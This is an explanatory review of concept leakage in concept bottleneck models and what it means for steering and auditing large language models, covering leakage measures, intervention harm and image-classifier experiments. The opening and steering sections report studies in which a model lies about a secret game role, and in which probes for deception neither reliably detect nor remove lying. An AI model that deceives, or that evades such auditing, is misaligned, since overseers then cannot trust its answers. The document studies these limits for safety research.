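# What concept leakage in concept bottleneck models implies for steering and auditing large language models

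## Concept bottlenecks, leakage and the editing of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a set of concepts people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. The design is meant to let users inspect the model by reading the estimates and correct it by overwriting wrong ones. People who work on the safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) hope for something similar. They look for concepts such as honesty or harmfulness inside a model, read them to learn what is driving its output, and edit them to change that output.

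Published experiments conflict on whether turning down "deception" features inside a language model makes it deceive less. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments in which Llama 3.3 70B played a text game where a player with a secret role does best by lying about it. Turning down internal features with automatic labels about deception as far as possible did not stop the model from claiming to be an ordinary Snail when the game had made it the Slugmaster, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen 3-4B, a much smaller model, and found that turning down the ten most common deception features made every deceptive response non-deceptive. But turning the same features up also made half of the deceptive responses non-deceptive,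 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply represent deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that strategic lying comes from computation spread over many features. A less obvious possibility is that a concept's label is correct but incomplete, because the concept also carries information that the label does not mention. Researchers on image classifiers have studied this problem, called leakage, since 2021, in models small enough for them to compare each concept with a known correct answer.

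### A bird, a wing and a correction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Each photograph came with 112 yes-or-no concepts describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. One network, $g$, estimates the concepts from the image $x$, so $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A second network, $f$, predicts the species from these estimates, so $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$.

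Suppose the photograph shows a bird with black wings, but $g$ gives a high value to "brown wing" and $f$ therefore picks the wrong species. A person who doesn't know the species can still see that the wing is black. In a concept intervention, they correct the wing colour, and $f$ runs again on the corrected concepts and may now pick the right species. Koh and colleagues simulated the person with the dataset's own labels. They corrected all the wing colours together, because someone looking at a wing would report its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour.

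Correcting a concept can change the predicted species because the image affects that prediction only through the concepts. If a network instead predicts the species directly from the image and outputs the concepts separately, changing a concept does not change the predicted species.

A concept value can be hard or soft. A hard value is 0 or 1, so the wing is either black or not. A soft value expresses a degree of confidence, either as a probability such as 0.88 or as the unbounded score from which the network calculates that probability. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* that when a concept is ambiguous in an image, the ambiguity can itself be evidence about the answer, which a hard value discards. But soft values complicate correction. Where $f$ takes unbounded scores, a person cannot simply enter "true",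 because no score means exactly that. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data when the concept was present and the 5th percentile when it was absent, a choice they call ad hoc.

They also compared three ways to train the two networks:

- In **independent** training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. The two networks meet only when the model is in use.
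- In **sequential** training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ then learns from the values that $g$ produces, errors and all.
- In **joint** training, both networks learn at once by minimising the error on the species plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

The choice of training method affects what happens when someone corrects a concept value. An independently trained $f$ has learned from true concept values, so a corrected value resembles its training inputs. A sequentially trained $f$ has adapted to the predictions of $g$. Under joint training, $f$ and $g$ adapt to each other, and $g$ can change what a concept value encodes to improve the predictions of $f$. Koh and colleagues found an early sign of this problem on a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays. When they replaced the concept estimates of a joint model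 trained with a very small $\lambda$ with the true values, its error increased slightly.

### Leakage

Concept leakage is information in a concept's learned representation beyond what the concept's name or label conveys. Suppose the "black wing" value tends to be 0.93 for crows and 0.88 for blackbirds. Both values correctly indicate a black wing, but the small difference between them also lets $f$ distinguish the species, and training will reward $f$ for using it. The concept is then impure. As Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, its value no longer works as a plain probability that the concept is present. The extra information may concern the answer, as it does here, or another concept, such as beak shape. Formal measures of leakage quantify each kind.

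Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, noticed the problem with a simple comparison. They went back to the knee X-rays, which have ten medical concepts, and trained models with only one concept at a time. They set these against a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. If a model's concept held only what its name says, the model should not do much better than the truth. The jointly trained models did far better: their error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor with the true value. Information about the arthritis grade was evidently getting through a channel that had one medical finding written on it. Sequential and independent models stayed close to the true-value predictor, and the team concluded that joint training was to blame. (The sequential models did beat the true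 value by a little on nine of the ten concepts.)

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) soon contradicted that diagnosis by showing leakage under sequential training too. In one experiment, a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after every 4 and 5 had been removed from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. Someone who knew only their true values could do no better than guess, but the model was right 69% of the time.

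This happens because $g$ outputs a probability rather than a bare "no", and that probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary $g$ has drawn between 4s and everything else. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so these small probabilities retain some of the rough structure of the data, which $f$ learned to use to tell odd digits from even ones. $g$ was never trained on the odd-or-even task, so although joint training may encourage leakage, soft values are enough to produce it.

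Lockhart and colleagues repeated the digit test and got 67% accuracy with soft values and 50%, which is chance, with hard (rounded) ones. They concluded that rounding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, each splitting the data along a random line, can together capture much of its structure. The two findings are compatible because two concepts that always round to 0 carry no information, while fifty yes-or-no answers can jointly pick out a small region of the data even if each one is crude. Rounding therefore limits how much a single concept can leak, but a large set of concepts can still leak information together.

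Much leakage occurs because the concept set is incomplete, meaning it lacks some of the information the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task whose answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no facts, and gave a jointly trained model concepts for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The concept bottleneck model scored 0.999, while a network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. The concept bottleneck model had encoded the missing fact in its values for the other two concepts, each of which predicted that fact with an AUC of about 0.75.

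Leakage can be useful because, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information another way. An accurate model therefore needs some leakage, which can be benign if correcting the concepts still helps. Corrections may not help, however. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, use the term "intervention harm" for cases where setting concepts to their true values raises the model's expected error.

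### Where a language model keeps a concept

An ordinary language model has no layer of named concepts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use and update. In Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. The output head stores a list of numbers $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. It scores each token by the dot product $u_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state, and tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

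Because the scores depend on $h$ in this simple way, pushing $h$ in some direction raises the scores of all the tokens whose lists point the same way. Researchers often treat a concept as such a direction. The classic example comes from older word models, where the step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence for directions for concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness and harmful behaviour. It also lists exceptions. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. Researchers therefore need to check whether a given concept is a direction in the model they are studying.

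One way to find the direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that tells apart hidden states from texts that do and do not involve the concept. The choice of concept matters a lot. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello, which represented the board, but not in the terms people first tried. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

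A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without concept labels, that learns to represent each of a language model's hidden states as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at once, out of what may be tens of thousands. Researchers name the features afterwards, often using another language model to suggest labels. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge more often in its answers.

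Steering changes a model's hidden state $h$ during generation to strengthen or weaken a concept, without retraining the model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a common method. Researchers average the hidden states for examples that show the concept, then subtract the average for examples that lack it to get a vector $v$. At each step of generation, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

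Adding a steering vector $v$ differs from correcting a bird's wing concept in a concept bottleneck model in two ways. There is usually no true value to write in, so someone has to choose $\alpha$. The model's output also doesn't have to go through $v$, because the rest of the hidden state still reaches the output head. Some developers have tried to close this gap by building a concept layer into the language model itself, as in Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which each concept's direction is one of the model's own parameters, so nobody has to estimate it after training.

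### Steering and auditing

People want named concepts for steering and for auditing, which means examining a model for unwanted behaviour or its causes. Steering only requires the edit to have the intended effect. A company that wants its chatbot to lie less can use a direction that describes deception badly, provided the lies go away and nothing else breaks. For auditing, the reading has to measure the concept it is named after. An auditor who clears a model because its "deception" reading is low needs that reading to be high whenever the model deceives.

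Koh and colleagues already noted in 2020 that even when a probe predicts a concept well, it may be unclear how to change only that concept.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about a mix of real things and things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe on the hidden state separated the invented from the real perfectly. Yet when they added the average difference between the two groups to the hidden state, the model declined to answer less often and made up more answers. One sparse autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to fifty times did not change how often the model declined. A different direction that also detected invented names, built from the words that tend to open a cautious answer, cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.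 The direction that was best at making the model decline was a weak detector of invented names.

By contrast, a single direction could both detect and control a formatting habit. The model habitually wrapped its JSON output in code markers, and adding the direction that detected this habit to the hidden state removed it in every case. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one predicts whether steering will work, and found that it does not. For now, the only way to know whether a direction is good for both purposes is to test it for both.

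Deception may be one of the concepts that are easier to detect than to edit. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found a direction that distinguished lies from honest answers across several model families, but subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of the eight cases tested, which is a very small sample. The labelled features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined worked badly for both detecting and editing deception, since most were rarely active while the models lied.

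Leakage can make a concept value unreliable for editing but not for reading, or the reverse. The "black wing" value of 0.88, for example, is accurate as a reading because the wing is black. But if a person raises it to 1 to confirm the colour, $f$ may call the blackbird a crow, because it has learned that higher values go with crows. For an auditor, information that leaks into other concepts is the greater problem. If a language model encodes signs of deception partly under "role-play" or "politeness", editing "deception" might still reduce lying somewhat, but a low "deception" reading would not prove that the model is honest.

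## What theory says about editing an impure concept

Suppose a language model must decide how to respond to risky questions. Its concept layer gives each question a "harmful" score between 0 and 1, which is the output head's only input. Half of the questions ask how to build weapons, and they score 0.9. The other half are risky medical questions, such as whether two drugs are safe together, and they score 0.7. The model should refuse the weapons questions and give careful help with the medical ones. Its output head has learned to refuse when the score is above 0.8 and to help otherwise, so it always responds correctly.

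The people who labelled the data counted both kinds of question as harmful, so the true value of the concept is always 1. When a supervisor sets every score to 1, the model refuses all the questions, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Accuracy falls even though the supervisor entered only true values, because the correction removed the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, which was the only information about the topic that reached the output head.

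### Leakage as surplus accuracy

One way to measure leakage is to ask how well anyone could do with the true concept values alone. In the example the true value never varies, so the best possible predictor is right half the time. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the accuracy that a model gains over that predictor:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\ 0)$$

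$\mathrm{ACC}_f$ is the model's accuracy with its own concept estimates, and $\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the accuracy of the best predictor that receives the true concept values. The "harmful" score has a surplus of 50 percentage points, and correcting the score lowered accuracy by the same amount.

If a model's output depends only on its concepts, correcting all of them must lower accuracy by at least the surplus. After the correction, the output head predicts from the true concept values alone, so it cannot be more accurate than the best predictor that uses those values. It may be less accurate, because it learned from different inputs. This argument does not hold for a model with a residual channel, which still has other information after the correction. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt such models from their definition, since a residual channel can legitimately raise accuracy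 above what the concepts allow.

Their definition simplifies an earlier one from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), which uses average log-probability instead of accuracy. In that paper's main example, a network learns to report the shape and size of a small white figure, and someone then tries to predict from those two reports whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left of the picture. Shape and size have nothing to do with position, so any success above chance is leakage. The paper shows that leakage cannot exceed the information that the unnamed factors (here, position) contain about the answer, and that a representation that encodes nothing about those factors has no leakage.

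The paper also claims the converse, that zero leakage means no trace of the unnamed factors, but this is not true in general. A concept may carry hidden information that is useless for the task at hand, in which case leakage on that task is zero even though the concept is impure and could leak on another task. The definition assumes that the data come from a set of underlying factors and that the answer depends only on the unnamed ones. The example is a picture, but the mathematics does not require one.

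### Measuring each concept separately

Surplus accuracy describes a whole model, so it cannot show which concept leaks. It also cannot detect leakage when the concept set is complete, because the best predictor is then already perfect.

To see this, suppose the example also includes harmless questions, half about weapons and half about medicine, so that there are four equally common kinds of question. The harmless questions all score 0.1 and should get a plain answer. Suppose the model also has a second concept, "medical", which it always predicts correctly as 0 or 1. The true values of "harmful" and "medical" together determine the right response, so the surplus is zero. But the output head may still not use "medical" and instead rely on the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, as before. If a supervisor then sets "harmful" to its true value for every question, the model refuses the risky medical questions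 and its accuracy falls to 75%.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use information theory to measure leakage for each concept. Two quantities are enough to follow them. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information $I(a, y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is then

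$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)\}}{H(y)}$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's value for the concept and $c_i$ is the true one. In the example, the right response is a refusal a quarter of the time, careful help a quarter of the time and a plain answer half the time, which makes 1.5 bits of entropy. The true "harmful" label provides 1 of those bits, because it separates plain answers from the rest. The model's score provides all 1.5, so the concepts-task leakage is $(1.5 - 1)/1.5$, or about 0.33. A negative difference would mean that the model had learned the concept badly, and the formula counts that as zero.

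Interconcept leakage compares how much two concepts reveal about each other in the model with how much they reveal about each other in reality:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\}, \qquad r(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the mutual information of two concepts, scaled by their entropies so that it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, "harmful" and "medical" are actually unrelated, since half of the questions on each topic are harmful. But they are related in the model's scores, where a question with a "harmful" score of 0.9 is never medical and one with a score of 0.7 always is. The interconcept leakage is about 0.41. This second measure is more relevant to an auditor who worries that another concept's score might contain signs of deception.

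Parisini and colleagues tested both measures on images and on synthetic tabular data. Concepts-task leakage was usually the better predictor of how badly a model did once all its concepts were set to their true values, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. They also point out that if accuracy drops after this edit, the concepts were leaking, but a rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage.

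Makonnen and colleagues instead measure the leakage of all the concepts together, as $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information about the answer that the model's predicted concept values hold beyond what the true values hold. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true values and another on both the true and predicted values, then comparing how well they predict the answer. In the example with both concepts, this measure is zero, like the surplus, because the true values leave nothing for the predicted values to add, so the problem shows up only in the measures for individual concepts.

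All of these measures require true concept labels, which are hard to get for something like deception. They are also hard to estimate when a concept is a long vector rather than a single number. The usual estimators have a bias that depends on the vector's length, so Parisini and colleagues advise against subtracting the information in a yes-or-no label from the information in a vector. They compare models with vector concepts only with each other. For a language model, the measures suit a concept's activation, which is one number, much better than the full hidden state.

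Parisini and colleagues identify an output head that is too simple for the task as another cause of leakage, besides weak concept training, soft values and incomplete concept sets. It can cause leakage even when the concepts are complete. If the answer depends on the concepts in a way a linear head cannot express, training can store the missing part of the calculation in the concept values. Language models usually have a linear output head.

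### Predicting a concept does not keep it pure

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training does not ensure that only the named concepts pass through the bottleneck. It rewards each component $z_j$ of the representation for predicting its concept $c_j$, but does not penalise it for holding other information. In the extreme case, $z_j$ could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

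This also makes it unclear what value a supervisor should write into the model when correcting a concept. To set "harmful" to true, the supervisor needs to know which score corresponds to "true", or more generally the distribution $p(z_j \mid c_j)$. In the example, "true" corresponds to 0.9 for weapons and 0.7 for medicine, so the right score depends on the question as well as the concept. Koh and colleagues worked around this by writing in the 95th percentile of the training scores, but here that would set every harmful question to 0.9, and the model would again refuse all of them.

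Almudévar and colleagues propose a stricter condition:

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$$

Once the true concept value is known, the input $X$ should give no further information about the component. A penalty added to training approximates this condition. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the component towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, removing differences within each group.

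In the original example, this penalty would push the scores for weapons and medical questions together. Setting "harmful" to true would no longer do damage, but only because accuracy would already be down to 50%. The same thing happened in one of their image tests, where the strongest penalty removed the unwanted information and cut accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. They do not count this drop as a failure, because it shows that the model had been relying on information outside its named concepts. Their derivation assumes that concepts and other factors together produce the input, and that noise is normally distributed, which makes the penalty easy to calculate. Neither assumption is specific to images.

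### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off. A concept set is complete if the input adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known, so that $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. If the set is incomplete, a model restricted to pure concepts has an accuracy ceiling that training cannot raise. In the original example, the concepts lack one bit of information, the topic, which limits accuracy to 50%. Since few people would use such a model, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage rather than eliminate it.

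Parisini and colleagues are less willing to accept that. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so training may encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. If the true concepts do not predict the answer well and nobody can supply more of them, Parisini and colleagues recommend concluding that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

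Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is that leakage can be benign if it is in the right place. Suppose that each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction overwrites, and a residual part $R_i$, which it leaves alone. $R$ stands for all the residual parts together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except the $i$-th. Benign leakage requires two conditions:

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

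$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that the information a concept adds about the answer is in the part that a correction changes, and that the residual does not duplicate it.

The original "harmful" score fails the first condition because the number that the supervisor overwrites also stores the topic, and no residual retains any information about it. Both conditions hold for the same four kinds of question, without the "medical" concept, if the model stores the topic separately. Given the true value of "harmful", the input contains another half bit of information about the right response, and the stored topic provides exactly that half bit. Given the topic, an accurate "harmful" value provides one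 bit, the same as the true label. An output head that uses both numbers properly can therefore respond correctly after a correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga sees the same goal in work on sparse autoencoders, where researchers look for features that respond to a single concept. Localisation can be read as a formal version of that goal. Successful steering with such a feature would then be a case of benign leakage, because the rest of the hidden state still carries everything else the model needs.

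However, the two conditions describe only what the representation contains, not how the output head uses it. An output head trained only on "harmful" scores of 0.7 and 0.9 may respond badly to a score of 1, wherever the topic is stored. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this and treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and correctable. Galeone and colleagues may have run into a similar problem when they amplified the feature for invented names and saw no effect.

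To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a task loss to the training objective, computed after every concept is set to its true value.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_f\big(y \mid g(x \mid C := c)\big)\right]$$

If the output head is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, its lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the true concepts and the residual, which equals $H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$. Training cannot change $H(Y \mid C)$, so it can lower this loss only by raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, which is what sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction leaves the residual unchanged and that training finds the best solution, but it assumes nothing about images.

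There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it will tend to follow anyway because neural networks favour simple solutions. When training keeps supplying the true concept values, it is simpler for a network to use them and store only what is missing than to store the same concept again elsewhere. This hypothesis is plausible and has some experimental support.

The defence is also stronger for steering than for auditing. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leaky model loses little compared with a pure one, because even a pure model cannot fully explain its predictions when its concept set is incomplete. But a pure model's output depends only on its named concepts, so an auditor can trace it completely, even when it is wrong. With a residual channel, some causes of the output have no name, however well corrections work.

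### When a true value makes things worse

Verghese and colleagues replied in October 2026 with a formal definition of intervention harm. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that someone corrects. Write $\hat{c}^{(S)}$ for the concept values after the correction, with true values for the concepts in $S$ and the model's own estimates for the rest, and let $z$ be the residual, which does not change. The expected loss after the correction, and the harm it does, are

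$$\mathcal{R}_S = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(y, f(\hat{c}^{(S)}, z)\big)\right], \qquad \eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$ is the expected loss with no correction. The correction is harmful if $\eta(S)$ is positive. If the loss is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one, the supervisor in the original example did harm of 0.5.

Full harm is the harm from correcting every named concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some of them. A model can have one without the other. For example, suppose an output head adds two readings, and one is too high by the same amount as the other is too low, so the total is right. Correcting both readings keeps the total right, but correcting only one makes it wrong. In practice, people would make partial corrections, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.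 When the concept set is incomplete, even a full correction is partial in a sense, because it leaves the unnamed factors unchanged.

Their Theorem 1 shows that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The proof uses a small artificial example. Let $C$ be a named concept, such as "harmful", and let $U$ be an unnamed fact, such as whether the user is in immediate danger. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The model must predict an urgency score $Y = C + bU$, where $b > 1$, so the unnamed fact counts for more. The model gets $C$ wrong with probability $p$.

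The residual stores whether $U$ differs from the model's reading of $C$ (0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ), rather than $U$ itself. Before any correction, the output head can recover $U$ exactly by combining the residual with that reading. But if someone corrects a wrong reading of $C$, the residual still refers to the old reading, so the output head gets $U$ wrong. The table shows one such question with $b = 10$, where both $C$ and $U$ are true and the right answer is 11.

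| | Reading of $C$ | Residual | $U$ as the head recovers it | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 (right) | 10 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 (right) | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 100 |

The correction replaces a small mistake with a large one. Averaged over all questions, the expected squared error rises from $p$ to $b^2 p$, or from 0.01 to 1 when $b = 10$ and the error rate is 1%. The harm has no upper limit because $b$ can be arbitrarily large.

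The correction makes mistakes larger but not more frequent, so the result is narrower than "arbitrarily harmful" may suggest. The share of wrong predictions is $p$ both before and after the correction. The size of the mistakes can grow without limit only because the answers themselves spread out as $b$ increases. Relative to the variance of the answers, the added loss is always less than $4p$, or 4% when the model gets the concept wrong 1% of the time. In the original "harmful" example, by contrast, accuracy falls by half.

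The proof does show a weakness in measuring sufficiency in bits. With an error rate of 1%, the residual lacks only about 0.08 of the one bit needed to identify $U$ from the true concept, but when $U$ matters a hundred times as much as $C$ in squared error, the rare failures add a large error. A different output head would not solve the problem, because after the correction the true concept and the residual identify $U$ only 99% of the time, and no head can recover the missing information. The model would need a better residual, such as one that stores $U$ itself.

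Verghese and colleagues explain intervention harm more generally as a mismatch. The output head learns how concepts and residual go together, and correcting one without the other can create a combination it never learned to handle. The mismatch in their proof is harder to spot because the reading and the residual are statistically independent, and all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common in training. The corrected combination is therefore ordinary but has the wrong meaning for this question, so a safeguard that flags only unusual internal states would not detect it.

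The theorem assumes squared loss, a residual that stays fixed and corrections that are always true. Its variables are coin tosses, so it is not specific to images or text. It proves that such a representation can exist, but not that training will produce one. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument about simplicity gives some reason to expect that training would store $U$ more directly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections. The theorem adds that meeting them almost exactly puts no upper limit on the harm.

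Training on fully corrected concepts does not rule out partial harm, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ ignores every state in which only some concepts have their true values. Verghese and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, that correcting one more concept should never increase the expected loss, whichever concepts are already corrected. A model with 50 concepts has $2^{50}$ possible sets of corrections, more than a quadrillion, which is too many to check, so they sample corrections during training and add a penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}$, for any increase in loss. In their experiments, the penalty made partial harm smaller and less common but did not eliminate it.

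Another approach is to let the residual change along with the concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the scores for concepts and residual as jointly normally distributed, with covariances that the network estimates from the input. When someone corrects all the concepts, the expected value of the residual moves from $\mu_r$ to

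$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\left(z_c^{\text{int}} - \mu_c\right)$$

where $z_c^{\text{int}}$ holds the corrected concept scores, $\mu_c$ the scores the network expected, $\Sigma_{rc}$ the covariances between residual and concepts, and $\Sigma_{cc}$ those among the concepts. The bigger the correction and the stronger the link, the more the residual moves.

The network estimates these covariances separately for each input, which matters in cases like the one Verghese and colleagues constructed. There, a single covariance for all questions would be zero, so the residual would not change. But the residual should move in the same direction as the reading of $C$ when $U$ is false, and in the opposite direction when $U$ is true. A network that learned both patterns could update the residual correctly. Marcou and colleagues have tested their design only on images, although the formula would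 apply equally to text.

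## Experiments on image classifiers

Theorem 1 leaves open whether ordinary training produces models whose predictions get worse when they are given the true concept values. This is easiest to check in image classifiers, because many of their datasets include a label for every concept. Researchers can replace a model's estimates of one or all concepts with those labels and record how its predictions change.

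Early experiments mostly looked for leakage and paid less attention to the damage a correction can do. In 2020 Koh and colleagues saw only a slight rise in error on the knee X-rays, and the main studies of 2021 and 2022 measured how much a concept revealed about the answer. Parisini and colleagues later showed how large the damage can be, using two models trained on computer-generated pictures of a coloured object in a room. Both models had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task, and differed only in $\lambda$, the weight of the concept labels in training. After a full correction, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ still had perfect accuracy, while the accuracy of the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell to about 33%, a difference that a user could not have predicted from their ordinary test scores.

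### Correcting only some of the concepts

Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on models with a residual channel, here a short list of unlabelled numbers that a correction leaves unchanged.

Their first study uses artificial data. Each example has 5 labelled concepts and 2, 5, 10 or 15 hidden ones. The model receives 64 noisy mixtures of all these concepts and answers a yes-or-no question that depends on a weighted sum of them. The researchers varied how much the hidden concepts counted in that sum. Five concepts allow only 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders in which to make them, so the researchers tested every one on 10,500 models. In models without special training, 84% of the orders were harmful, meaning that at some point the model did worse than it had with no correction. When the answer depended more on the hidden concepts, harmful orders were more common and a full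 correction did more harm, but the worst partial correction was no worse.

Verghese and colleagues then added two losses to the training. The endpoint loss is Espinosa Zarlenga's $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which trains the model only for the state in which every labelled concept has its true value. The monotonic loss trains it for the steps on the way there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\right]$$

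Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example once the concepts in $S$ have been set to their true values, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is the amount by which correcting $i$ raises the loss, or zero if the loss doesn't rise. The average is over examples and over five randomly drawn steps per training batch, with early and late steps equally likely. Because the formula takes the maximum for each example separately, a correction that helps most examples still incurs a penalty for the ones it harms.

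A model could also lower this penalty by getting worse at estimating concepts, since there would then be more errors to correct. To prevent this, the monotonic loss adjusts only the residual channel and the output head, not the concept estimates. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two new losses and the usual task and concept losses.

On the artificial data, the endpoint loss made full corrections helpful on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective against harm from full corrections. With moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

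### The same test on birds

The second study uses the 11,788 bird photographs. Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 recorded for each image, with some sets more informative about the species than others. They scored each set by training a classifier on the true values of its concepts and dividing that classifier's loss by the loss of one that used only the frequency of each species. The scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, so by this measure even the best set left 60% of the uncertainty about the species.

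For each set, they trained three models: one with neither of the new losses, one with the endpoint loss and one with both. They then sampled 512 correction orders and corrected the concepts one by one on 2,374 test photographs.

Without the new losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, the same correction lowered it by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, at least one partial correction made the model perform worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%.

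These percentages count any rise in the average loss above 0.00000001, and each order passes through 49 partial corrections where such a rise can occur, so they can be high even when the harm is small. For each model, the worst partial correction found in the 512 orders raised the loss by an average of 0.0054 over the 80 concept sets with the endpoint loss alone, and by 0.0004 with both losses. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 is like that probability falling from 50% to 49.7%. With both losses, it would fall to 49.98%. Both changes are too small for someone correcting concepts to notice, although an average over thousands of photographs can hide a few large losses.

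The benefits were just as small. In the models with the endpoint loss, supplying 50 true values together reduced the loss by only 0.0019. These models probably get most of their information through the residual channel. If so, corrections do little harm partly because they have little effect overall.

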